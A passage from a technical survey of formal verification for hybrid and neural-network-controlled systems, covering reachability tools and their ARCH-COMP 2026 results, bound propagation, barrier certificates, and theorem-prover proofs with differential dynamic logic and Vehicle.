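Errors have more time to build up over long horizons, but the dynamics can also shrink them. In the enzyme model, nearby trajectories converge. JuliaReach started with a range of width 0.2 for one of the model's variables and ended, after 20 time units, with a width of 0.031. DynIbex ended with a width of 2.07 for the same variable, so the final width depends heavily on the method.

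### From HyTech to the 2026 competition

HyTech, one of the first tools, could compute with exact polyhedra in the 1990s because it handled systems in which each variable's rate of change does not depend on the state. Later tools gave up exactness to handle more complex dynamics. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that SpaceEx can handle linear hybrid systems with hundreds of variables, and that Flow*, which uses Taylor models, can handle nonlinear systems with tens of variables. Researchers have analyzed linear systems without jumps that have more than a billion variables by exploiting sparse equations and requirements that involve only a few of the variables.

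The linear category of the ARCH-COMP competition had eight tools in 2020 but only two, CORA and JuliaReach, in 2026. The competition's report (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives both tools' results on eight benchmarks. The largest benchmark models heat spreading through a block, with one variable for the temperature at each point of a mesh. Both tools solved it with 125,000 variables, CORA in 20 minutes and JuliaReach in 53, although JuliaReach checked only moments 0.02 time units apart. Neither solved the version with a million variables, for which the full matrix would take eight terabytes to store.

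Developers often tune their tools to known benchmarks, so the organisers also generated random systems that nobody had seen in advance. They placed the unsafe sets close to the reachable sets to make the problems hard. CORA solved all six sizes, taking 27 seconds on a system with 5,000 variables. JuliaReach solved the three smallest, with up to 100 variables.

Uncertainty about when jumps happen proved harder to handle than a large number of jumps. A model of an electric brake jumps 1,001 times, at moments fixed by a clock. JuliaReach verified it in 0.1 seconds and CORA in 23. In another benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a station and may abort the manoeuvre. When the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, JuliaReach needed 1.2 seconds and CORA 11. When it could come at any moment in the first 240 minutes, CORA needed 239 seconds and JuliaReach gave no result.

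A benchmark with a platoon of three vehicles shows how greater precision increases running time. The vehicles can lose radio contact at any moment, and the tools must prove that the vehicles keep their distance for 20 seconds. For a stricter distance limit, CORA doubled the permitted number of generators and more than halved its time step, which raised its running time from 8 to 25 seconds. JuliaReach's running time rose from 22 to 180 seconds. CORA also verified a version with no time limit, in which contact is lost only within certain time windows. It enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1 percent and showed that the system later re-enters this enlarged set, so continuing the analysis would add no new states.

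The nonlinear category had six tools and seven benchmarks in 2026. Two of the tools rely on theorem proving and barrier certificates. Geretti and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for the four that compute flowpipes:

| Benchmark | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Chemical reaction, fastest rates | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
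| Two coupled oscillators | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest initial set | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Predators and prey | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft approach | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Power grid after a fault | – | 299 | – | – |

The times are not always for the same problem. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time, so its run used constant disturbances on the car, which is an easier case. For the oscillators, DynIbex started from five sets in which one variable has an extreme value, rather than from the full initial set.

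The spacecraft may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes, which splits the computed set of reachable states into many pieces. Ariadne had no way to recombine them and did not finish. The power grid has 15 differential equations coupled to 27 algebraic ones. That is far fewer equations than in the largest linear benchmark, yet only CORA could analyse the grid over the full 5 seconds.

Many of these results also required expert tuning. On the oscillators, CORA's developers split the initial set into 13 parts and added two artificial guards across the flow to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably. For the chemical reaction, JuliaReach's developers changed the error tolerance partway through the run. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, who work on Flow*, say that different choices of time step, polynomial degree and merging strategy lead to vastly different running times and errors.

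## Reachable sets with a neural controller in the loop

When a neural network controls the plant, the plant's input depends on the state, so a tool cannot fix the range of that input in advance. It has to compute the possible commands as the analysis proceeds. Most tools alternate between the network and the plant:

1. Enclose the commands. For the current set of states, compute a set that contains every output the network can produce.
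2. Hold the command. Under sample-and-hold, the command stays constant for one control period, so the tool adds it to the plant as an extra variable that does not change.
3. Propagate the plant. Compute a flowpipe for one period and check each of its sets against the requirement.
4. Repeat, starting from the set of states at the end of the period.

For the cruise controller, suppose the network's commands for all starting states lie between −1 and 0. The car's acceleration lags behind the command, so after 0.1 seconds it is only between −0.19 and −0.01 metres per second squared. The second round starts from the states reached at that point, and 50 rounds cover the 5 seconds. The proof is complete if the gap is large enough in every set of every round.

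### The link between state and command

A system with one variable and two neurons is enough to show where this procedure loses precision. The state x₀ starts between −1 and 1, and one step changes it to

x₁ = x₀ + 0.5u, with u = ReLU(−x₀) − ReLU(x₀)

One of the two neurons is always 0, and the command is u = −x₀. Each step therefore halves the state, and the true range of x₁ is −0.5 to 0.5.

A tool that uses plain intervals bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1 and x₁ is between −1.5 and 1.5. The range for u is exact, but the range for x₁ is too wide because the tool combines every state with every command, including x₀ = 1 with u = 1, although the network's output at x₀ = 1 is −1. After ten steps, the computed range is −58 to 58, so the tool cannot rule out that the controller destabilises the system, even though the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

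Bound propagation keeps the link by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input instead of with constants. For an input y between −1 and 1, ReLU(y) is never below 0.5y and never above 0.5y + 0.5. To get an upper bound on u, the tool takes the upper bound for ReLU(−x₀) and subtracts the lower bound for ReLU(x₀), which gives −x₀ + 0.5. The lower bound is −x₀ − 0.5. In the formula for x₁, part of x₀ now cancels:

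0.5x₀ − 0.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5x₀ + 0.25

The computed range is −0.75 to 0.75. This is still 1.5 times as wide as the true range, but it shrinks at every step and reaches −0.056 to 0.056 after ten steps.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method behind one of the leading open-loop verifiers. If a ReLU neuron's input y is always positive or always negative, the neuron is linear and needs no approximation. Otherwise, if y ranges from l to u, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the neuron from above, and the line αy, for any slope α between 0 and 1, bounds it from below. The algorithm works backwards from the network's output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the neuron's weight in the expression so far. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, whose minimum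 over a box is easy to find from the signs of its coefficients. Running the same procedure on the earlier layers gives the input range of each hidden neuron.

The choice of slope affects how tight the range is. In the example, α = 0 gives the range −1 to 1, α = 0.5 gives −0.75 to 0.75, and α = 1 happens to give the exact answer. Every choice is valid, so a tool can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any step. A pass through the network takes about as long as computing a gradient, and graphics processors can run many passes at once.

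The method also covers operations in a plant's equations. A sine lies between suitable tangents and chords, and a product of two variables lies between planes. For a discrete-time system, a tool can therefore bound the network and the plant together as a single function.

### Splitting the problem

If the bounds are too loose, the tool can divide the set of states and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at zero makes the bounds exact. For x₀ between 0 and 1, each neuron stays on one linear piece, so x₁ = 0.5x₀ and ranges from 0 to 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 to 0.

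Branch-and-bound automates this. In the pipeline of Li and colleagues, a gradient search first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, the verifier bounds the whole box once. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in two, discards every part for which the bounds prove the requirement, and splits the rest again. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once. If it runs out of time before discarding every part, it returns "unknown".

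The choice of which variable to split makes a large difference. The simplest rule is to halve the widest variable. A better rule is to halve the one with the highest score, where the score is the variable's width times the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound. This score estimates how much the variable contributes to the uncertainty. In the cruise requirement at the starting time, the lead car's position has coefficient 1 and a range of 20 metres, so its score is 20. The ego car's speed has coefficient −1.4 and a range of 0.2, so its score is only 0.28, and halving it would barely reduce the uncertainty.

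A tool can also split on a neuron instead of a variable. One part contains the states that make the neuron's input positive, and the other contains those that make it negative. The neuron then applies a single linear function to its input in each part, but the parts are no longer boxes. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the multipliers that incorporate these conditions into the bound propagation.

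### How tools combine the network with the plant

The first tools built on existing reachability software. Sherlock fitted a polynomial to the network on the current set, bounded the error of the fit, and passed the polynomial to Flow*. Verisig converted a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton whose modes represent the layers, using the fact that the sigmoid function s(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) satisfies the differential equation s′ = s(1 − s). Flow* could then analyse the network and the plant as one system, but it had to solve differential equations to evaluate the network.

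NNV represents sets as stars, which are like zonotopes except that their factors can obey additional linear constraints. NNV can cut a star exactly where a ReLU neuron switches between its linear pieces, so it can compute a ReLU network's exact output set, but each neuron that requires a cut can double the number of stars. It can also use an over-approximation that takes less computation. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). NNV took part in the competition in 2025 but not in 2026.

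Current tools differ mainly in how much of the link between state and command they preserve, and at what cost.

**The plant's representation for both.** CORA pushes polynomial zonotopes through the network as well as through the plant. In the example, it could write the state as x₀ = α, with α between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output becomes a linear function of α plus a new factor for the approximation error, and the next state is

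x₁ = 0.5α + 0.125β₁ − 0.125β₂

where β₁ and β₂ are also between −1 and 1. The same α appears in the state and in the command, so the two cancel as they should, and the range is again −0.75 to 0.75. With higher-degree polynomials, CORA can follow a curved activation function more closely. POLAR, an earlier tool, does something similar with Taylor models. The drawback is that such representations come from control theory and were not designed for networks with many neurons.

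Some tools analyse the network and the plant separately. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds for the network by bound propagation and inserts them into the Taylor models that Flow* uses for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. Each analysis can use the method that suits it best, although converting between representations may lose some precision. Of the three tools, immrax prioritises speed the most. In its simplest form, it builds a new system whose variables are the lower and upper bounds of each original variable. A single simulation of that system encloses all runs of the original.

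**Mixed-integer programs.** OVERTVerify and OvertPoly enclose the plant's nonlinear functions between piecewise-linear ones and give each ReLU neuron a binary variable that indicates which of its two linear pieces is active. An optimisation solver then searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable. On the two-neuron example, this gives the exact answer without manual splitting. However, the solver may have to try very many combinations of pieces, and these tools accept only piecewise-linear networks.

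**Branch-and-bound on the whole loop.** CLIPPER (Akinwande et al., September 2026) unrolls all the time steps into one graph that contains a copy of the network and of the plant's equations for each step. To bound a nonlinear function of several variables, it computes lower and upper values on a grid, then fits one plane below the lower values and another above the upper values. These planes have the same form as the bounds for neurons, so bound propagation can run through the entire graph.

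CLIPPER first computes a box for each time step from the box before it, which is fast but discards the links between variables. Where the boxes are too coarse, it expresses a later state directly as a linear function of the starting state and the disturbances. It can also split the set of states at any step. In a test that used 96 parts for both methods, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25 percent more computing time.

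### Working backwards from the unsafe states

All these tools start from the initial states, whereas backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and computes which states can lead to them. Suppose that x₁ between 0.4 and 0.5 is unsafe in the two-neuron example. The linear bounds above imply that x₀ must be at least 0.3, since a smaller x₀ would keep x₁ below 0.4. For x₀ between 0.3 and 1, each neuron stays on one linear piece, so the tool can repeat the calculation with exact formulas, which narrows the range to x₀ between 0.8 and 1.

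Backward reachability is difficult with a neural network because many different inputs can lead to the same output. Disturbances complicate it further, because the set to compute then depends on the property being proved. A proof that the system avoids unsafe states must account for every state that *may* lead to one, so an approximate set has to contain the exact set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the set can include only states that *must* lead there whatever the disturbance, so any approximation has to lie inside the exact set.

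Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward reachability analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. On the unicycle benchmark, they computed reachable sets for 47 steps forward from the initial states and 3 steps backward from the target. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, they must show that none of the 47 forward sets contains an unsafe state and that the last one contains no state that could lead to an unsafe state in the remaining 3 steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, they must show that the last forward set lies inside a set of states from which the system is certain to reach it.

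Combining forward and backward analysis saves time on some problems but not others. With the largest unicycle network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to settle both properties. The combined method took 385 seconds for the goal property and 409 for the avoidance property, which is almost four times as fast in total. For the attitude of a rigid body, a problem with six variables, the combined method's two runs together took about twice as long as forward analysis alone. For TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, forward analysis finished in about 3 seconds and the backward steps only added work. These tests used the forward method behind OvertPoly as the baseline, and CLIPPER has since verified a unicycle benchmark about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly. It is not yet known whether backward steps would still save time with a faster forward tool.

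### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues report the following proof times, in seconds, for the three tools that used sample-and-hold. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
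| TORA with a ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

The cruise controller was among the easiest systems to verify. The fourth tool, immrax, needed only 0.12 seconds, though for a network that acts continuously. The proofs do not cover a lead car that brakes harder than the modeled one, or anything that happens after the first five seconds.

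The quadrotor has 12 variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Its controller must bring it to a certain altitude and keep it there. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes, which accounts for much of its nearly hour-long running time. CORA's approach worked far better. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004. Each range is then a hundredth as wide, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original volume. A tool reported to have "verified the quadrotor for a smaller initial set" may therefore have covered very little of the original set.

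No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below 0.2 plus a small multiple of the distance. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear requirement, the only one in the competition, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set also grew out of control even though simulated runs looked stable. The highest starting speeds are also close to the limit. At the nearest starting point, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so even a slight over-approximation in the first steps can cross the limit. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198, and the proof took 7 seconds.

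CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is difficult because the analysis has to pass through the network 500 times. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, and the pole must be almost perfectly still between the 8th and the 10th second. CORA took 227 seconds to prove the requirement with each starting range shrunk to 40 percent of its width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach lists the result for a benchmark called "Balancing", apparently the same one, as unknown.

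VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, takes very little computing time because it runs for only ten steps. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and the advisory with the highest score wins. CROWN-Reach therefore checks at every step that the same advisory wins for all states in the current set. CORA and CROWN-Reach both obtained these verdicts, each in less than half a second:

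| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle response | Pilot always picks the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | violation |
| −25.5 | violation | violation |
| −28.5 | violation | violation |

Each violation involves a sequence of responses that the rules permit, so the violations show that the system is not safe for all pilots. The "safe" verdicts are not conclusive, even in the last column, because the "worst" response is the worst only at that step. A different response might lead the networks to issue a worse advisory later, so the table does not establish that −19.5 is safe for all sequences of responses.

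Finding a violation is usually quick. Two tools disproved the requirement for the "more robust" double-pendulum network in about a second or less by starting from the highest value of every variable, while CORA took 5.6 seconds. An ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors, so CORA and JuliaReach compute a reachable set around the violating run to confirm that the violation is real. The "more robust" network has to meet a stricter requirement than the "less robust" one, so its failure does not show that it is the worse controller.

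The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. The main progress was in speed. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models, its time for the less robust double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for the ReLU version of TORA fell from 232 seconds to 66.

### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

CLIPPER was not in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues tested it separately on 12 instances from nine of the benchmarks, after replacing each plant's differential equations with a step-by-step approximation. They also tested three of the competition's tools, adapted to the same approximations, and the two mixed-integer tools.

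CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12. In six cases it proved the requirement. In the other four, the requirement does not hold in discrete time, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed reachable sets. CORA solved eight instances, immrax seven, and the remaining three tools four each. The times in seconds for the six proofs were:

| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
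| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 12 | 111 |
| TORA with a ReLU network | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

The clearest comparison is with the two mixed-integer tools. CLIPPER encloses the plant's equations much as OvertPoly does but replaces the search over binary variables with bound propagation, and it was faster on every instance that either tool supports. It also accepts smooth activation functions, which the mixed-integer tools cannot handle and which appear in seven of the eight instances they do not support.

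CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks. The vehicle turns in these systems, which rotates the set of states. CLIPPER reports each set as an axis-aligned box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect and compensates by splitting more, which takes time. CORA also computed the smallest final set on six instances, and CLIPPER did so on two.

CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and on spacecraft docking, as did every other tool in the comparison. CORA failed on the quadrotor even though it proved the continuous-time version in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach failed on the cruise controller, which it had handled in 3 seconds in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues had to change CROWN-Reach's source code to make it work in discrete time. They checked their settings against those each tool uses in the competition, but some of the differences may still come from the conversion to discrete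 time rather than the methods.

The tests also don't establish whether CLIPPER achieves its main goal, which is to extend the success of open-loop verifiers with large networks to closed loops. CLIPPER never split on a neuron in these benchmarks, because nearly all of the imprecision came from the plant. In the first pass over the unicycle, for example, only 7 of the network's neurons could switch between their linear pieces. Benchmarks with larger networks would test this goal better.

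### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verification is easier if small changes in the network's input do not sharply change its output. The navigation benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and arrive at a goal after 6 seconds, tests this with two controllers. Both have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to individual states. For the other, the training procedure computed the network's outputs over a set of states near each state and adjusted the weights based on that set.

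CORA took 412 seconds with the standard network, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly, and 2.3 seconds with the network produced by set-based training, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. In CLIPPER's discrete-time tests, set-based training cut the time by a factor of eight. Every tool did better on the set-trained network, which suggests that the network itself is easier to analyse and not merely better suited to CORA, whose developers helped devise the training method. But this is one pair of networks on one task, and the competition report does not compare how well the two controllers drive.

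Bound propagation suits such training because the bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights. Li and colleagues describe two approaches. One includes the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns to satisfy the requirement with a provable margin. The other alternates between training and verification, and adds each counterexample the verifier finds to the training data. Both approaches still need a separate verification run for the final proof, since training only makes that run more likely to succeed.

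A more radical option is to choose a type of network that is easier to verify. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) study networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form. On an interval, such a polynomial is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, and its value lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. A verifier can therefore read a neuron's bounds directly from its coefficients, and halving the interval yields new coefficients with tighter bounds.

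Albool and Shoukry use this property in backward analysis to compute an inner and an outer approximation at the same time. In one example, they merged a controller for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and a linearised version of the robot's dynamics into a single Bernstein network. The guarantees apply to this substitute, and they assessed its agreement with the original simulation only by experiment.

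## Invariants, barrier certificates and machine-checked proofs

The proofs for the cruise controller cover only five seconds, but a proof that uses an invariant has no time limit. An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If an invariant contains every initial state and no unsafe one, the system is safe forever, and we can prove this without computing its trajectories.

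### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant by means of a function B that assigns a number to every state. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions for a closed loop x′ = f(x):

1. B is at most 0 on every initial state.
2. B is above 0 on every unsafe state.
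3. Wherever B = 0, B decreases along the flow, so its rate of change ∇B · f(x) is negative.

Suppose some run went from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would start at or below 0 and end above 0, so there would be a last moment when B = 0, after which B stayed positive. But by the third condition B is falling at that moment, so it would be negative immediately afterwards. This is a contradiction, so no such run can exist. A rate of 0 would not be enough. For example, if x′ = 1 and B = x³, the rate of B at x = 0 is 0, but B still goes from negative to positive there.

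Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁
x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The controller, u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), pushes both variables towards zero. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the states within 1 of the point (2, 2) are unsafe. The candidate barrier certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is 0 on the circle of radius 1 around the origin.

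On the initial states, B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The unsafe states are at least 1.83 from the origin, so B is at least 2.3 there. The rate of change of B is

(1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂² − 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²)

On the circle, x₁x₂ is at most ½, so the first term is at most 0.7. The second term is never positive. The last two add up to at most −1, because neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the system is safe for all time.

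With a neural controller, the network replaces u₁ and u₂. Only the third condition involves the network, so the verifier has to bound the network and the plant's equations together on the surface B = 0, once instead of 50 times in a row. Bound propagation can do this because Li and colleagues reduce such conditions to checking the sign of one expression over a region.

These conditions assume a controller that reacts continuously. Under sample-and-hold, the command depends on an earlier reading, so the state has to include the held command and a clock. Related certificates for stochastic systems bound the probability of failure.

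### Learning a certificate

The hard part is finding B. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a loop between a learner and a verifier, which underlies tools such as FOSSIL:

1. Sample a finite number of states.
2. Train a neural network to serve as B, with a penalty for every sampled state that violates its condition.
3. Let a verifier, usually a logic solver, search the whole continuous region for a violating state.
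4. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again. If it shows that none exists, B is a certificate.

In the example, a learner might first propose a circle of radius 0.5. The verifier could then return the initial state (0.6, 0), where B = 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. This point rules out the candidate but does not show that the system is unsafe, because runs from it may never reach an unsafe state.

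According to *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), the loop continues until the verifier confirms that no counterexample exists or somebody stops it, so it may never end on its own. It cannot succeed if the system is unsafe, because no certificate exists. It can also fail on a safe system, because the network is too small to represent a suitable B, training does not find one, or the verifier runs out of time on a valid B. The failure looks the same to the user in all these cases, so an engineer who suspects that the system is unsafe has to look for an unsafe run separately.

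Kranzlmüller and colleagues replace the loop with a single training procedure. Their loss function covers whole sets of states, penalising the highest value that B might take on the initial states, the lowest it might take on the unsafe states, and the highest rate of change on the surface B = 0. That surface moves whenever the weights change, so in each iteration the algorithm encloses it again by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B cannot be 0. All these bounds are over-approximations, so a loss of exactly zero proves that B is a barrier certificate. If the loss stays above zero, the result is inconclusive, as it is when the loop does not end.

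In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) judged that nobody had scaled learned barrier certificates in continuous time beyond simple linear controllers. Their method leaves the network out of the difficult part of the proof.

### Control envelopes and differential dynamic logic

A control envelope is a rule that permits many actions in each state and forbids the rest. If every permitted action keeps the system safe, any controller that stays inside the envelope also keeps it safe, whatever the controller's internal structure.

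Envelopes and plants can both be written as programs in differential dynamic logic (dL). These programs can make ordinary assignments, give a variable an arbitrary value (v := \*), continue only if a condition Q holds (?Q), follow a differential equation for any length of time within a permitted region, and repeat any number of times (a star after the brackets). The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α. In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, the user supplies the ideas of the proof and the prover checks every step.

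Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a toy car at position p whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The car must keep p above 0. The envelope permits any v with p + Tv > 0:

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})\*] p > 0

The proof is by induction over control cycles, with p > 0 as the invariant. Suppose it holds at the start of a cycle. If v is positive or zero, p does not fall. If v is negative, p falls for at most T seconds, so it stays at or above its starting value plus Tv, which the envelope keeps above 0. So p > 0 also holds at the start of the next cycle, and therefore after any number of cycles.

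A technique called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about a single decision, here p + Tv > 0 for the new velocity v. The remaining step is to check whether the network's output satisfies this formula for every p > 0. Checking the network without its plant is enough here because the formula comes from a proof about the closed loop. Normally, the check would have to include the plant.

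For realistic plants, the formulas contain products and squares of variables, which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that splits such a query into linear ones and handles the remaining cases exactly. Their running example is a cruise controller that follows a car driving at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only if the gap is large enough. The guarantee holds for trips of any length. On the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others.

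### A neural car on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a public case study in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. Their model has two cars in one lane. The ego car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes may deliver less than full power. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within its limits. Speeds stay between 0 and a maximum. The bound at 0 matters for a proof without a time limit, because in the equations of the cruise benchmark the braking lead car would start driving backwards after about 16 seconds.

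The envelope for following another car depends on stopping distances. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and that T is 1 second. Each car needs 90 metres to stop. If the ego car holds its speed, it may cover another 30 metres before it can react, so the gap must exceed a car's length by more than 30 metres. If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it covers 32.5 metres, reaches 35 metres per second and then needs 122.5 metres to stop. The total is 155 metres, so the gap must exceed a car's length by more than 65 metres. If the gap is too small for either action, the envelope permits only braking.

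KeYmaera X verified that this envelope prevents collisions forever, for all values of the parameters, provided that braking immediately from the starting state would have avoided a crash. A second theorem covers driving ahead of the other car. Checking all the proofs takes about three minutes of computing time.

The networks performed worse. The ones supplied with the case study did not match its written specification, because their "brake" action only lowered the target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target speed of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained two new networks that brake, idle or accelerate directly. They used the verifier NCubeV to list every region of states in which a network leaves the envelope, then started simulations from those regions.

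| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions outside the envelope | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time (hours) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Crashes found in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns are not directly comparable, since the second network's check covered up to five cars and the first network's only two.

The first network could have avoided all 538 crashes in normal traffic by braking. Its training included few emergency stops, because the simulator's other drivers seldom make them. In a separate test where the car ahead braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which braking would have prevented the crash.

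The second network's training included many more emergency stops. Its small size, two layers of 16 neurons, also made it faster to verify. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the verifier found thousands of untested starting points from which it does crash.

In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused this discrepancy. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but nearly all of those caused by the network remained.

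The study established a way to use an unsafe network safely, though it proved neither network safe. A monitor checks each action against the envelope and brakes if the action is not permitted. A shield picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest. With either one, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The guarantee still depends on the model. For instance, the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, and the shield's check had to be loosened to handle them.

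An envelope can also forbid safe behavior. If a network leaves the envelope in some state, the proof of safety no longer applies, but the system may never crash from there. Finding the envelope and its invariant also takes knowledge of the plant. Proofs need maintenance too. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of open-source driving software, reuses a published vehicle model but redoes the proofs from scratch because newer releases of KeYmaera X lack several commands used in the old proofs.

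### Joining network proofs to theorem provers

Teuber and colleagues prove the envelope safe with one tool, check the network with another, and connect the two results with a pen-and-paper argument, where mistakes can occur. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) call this problem the embedding gap in *Vehicle*. A proof about a car uses metres, but the network may expect inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Engineers also typically write the same property three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover. In the Vehicle language, they write it once, in metres, and a compiler produces the three versions.

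Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step the network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change of velocity c. The proof needs one property of the network: if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, then

|c + 2s − r| < 1.25

Substituting the property into the equations of motion shows why it is enough. The old position, velocity and wind speed cancel, which leaves the car's next position as the sum of four quantities: the latest change in the wind (at most 1), twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25) and the network's deviation (below 1.25). The total is below 3, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 of the centre, and the same argument applies at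 every later step.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle from one theorem prover, Agda, to four, adding Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved the crosswind car safe in all four. In Rocq they also verified a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, whose concentration in the blood changes continuously. The device's neural network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, chooses each dose from the current concentration and four facts about the patient. They used the verifier Marabou to show that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose never exceeds the safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then extends this result to any sequence of doses, assuming that doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the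 next.

The theorem prover accepts the network's property as an axiom or assumption without checking Marabou's result, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could invalidate the theorem. Daggitt and colleagues expect future network verifiers to export proofs that the theorem prover can check. The theorem also covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it.

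### Language models that propose proofs

Much of the effort in these methods goes into guessing the right invariant, and in 2026 several groups used language models to do this. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because a solver or theorem prover checks each guess.

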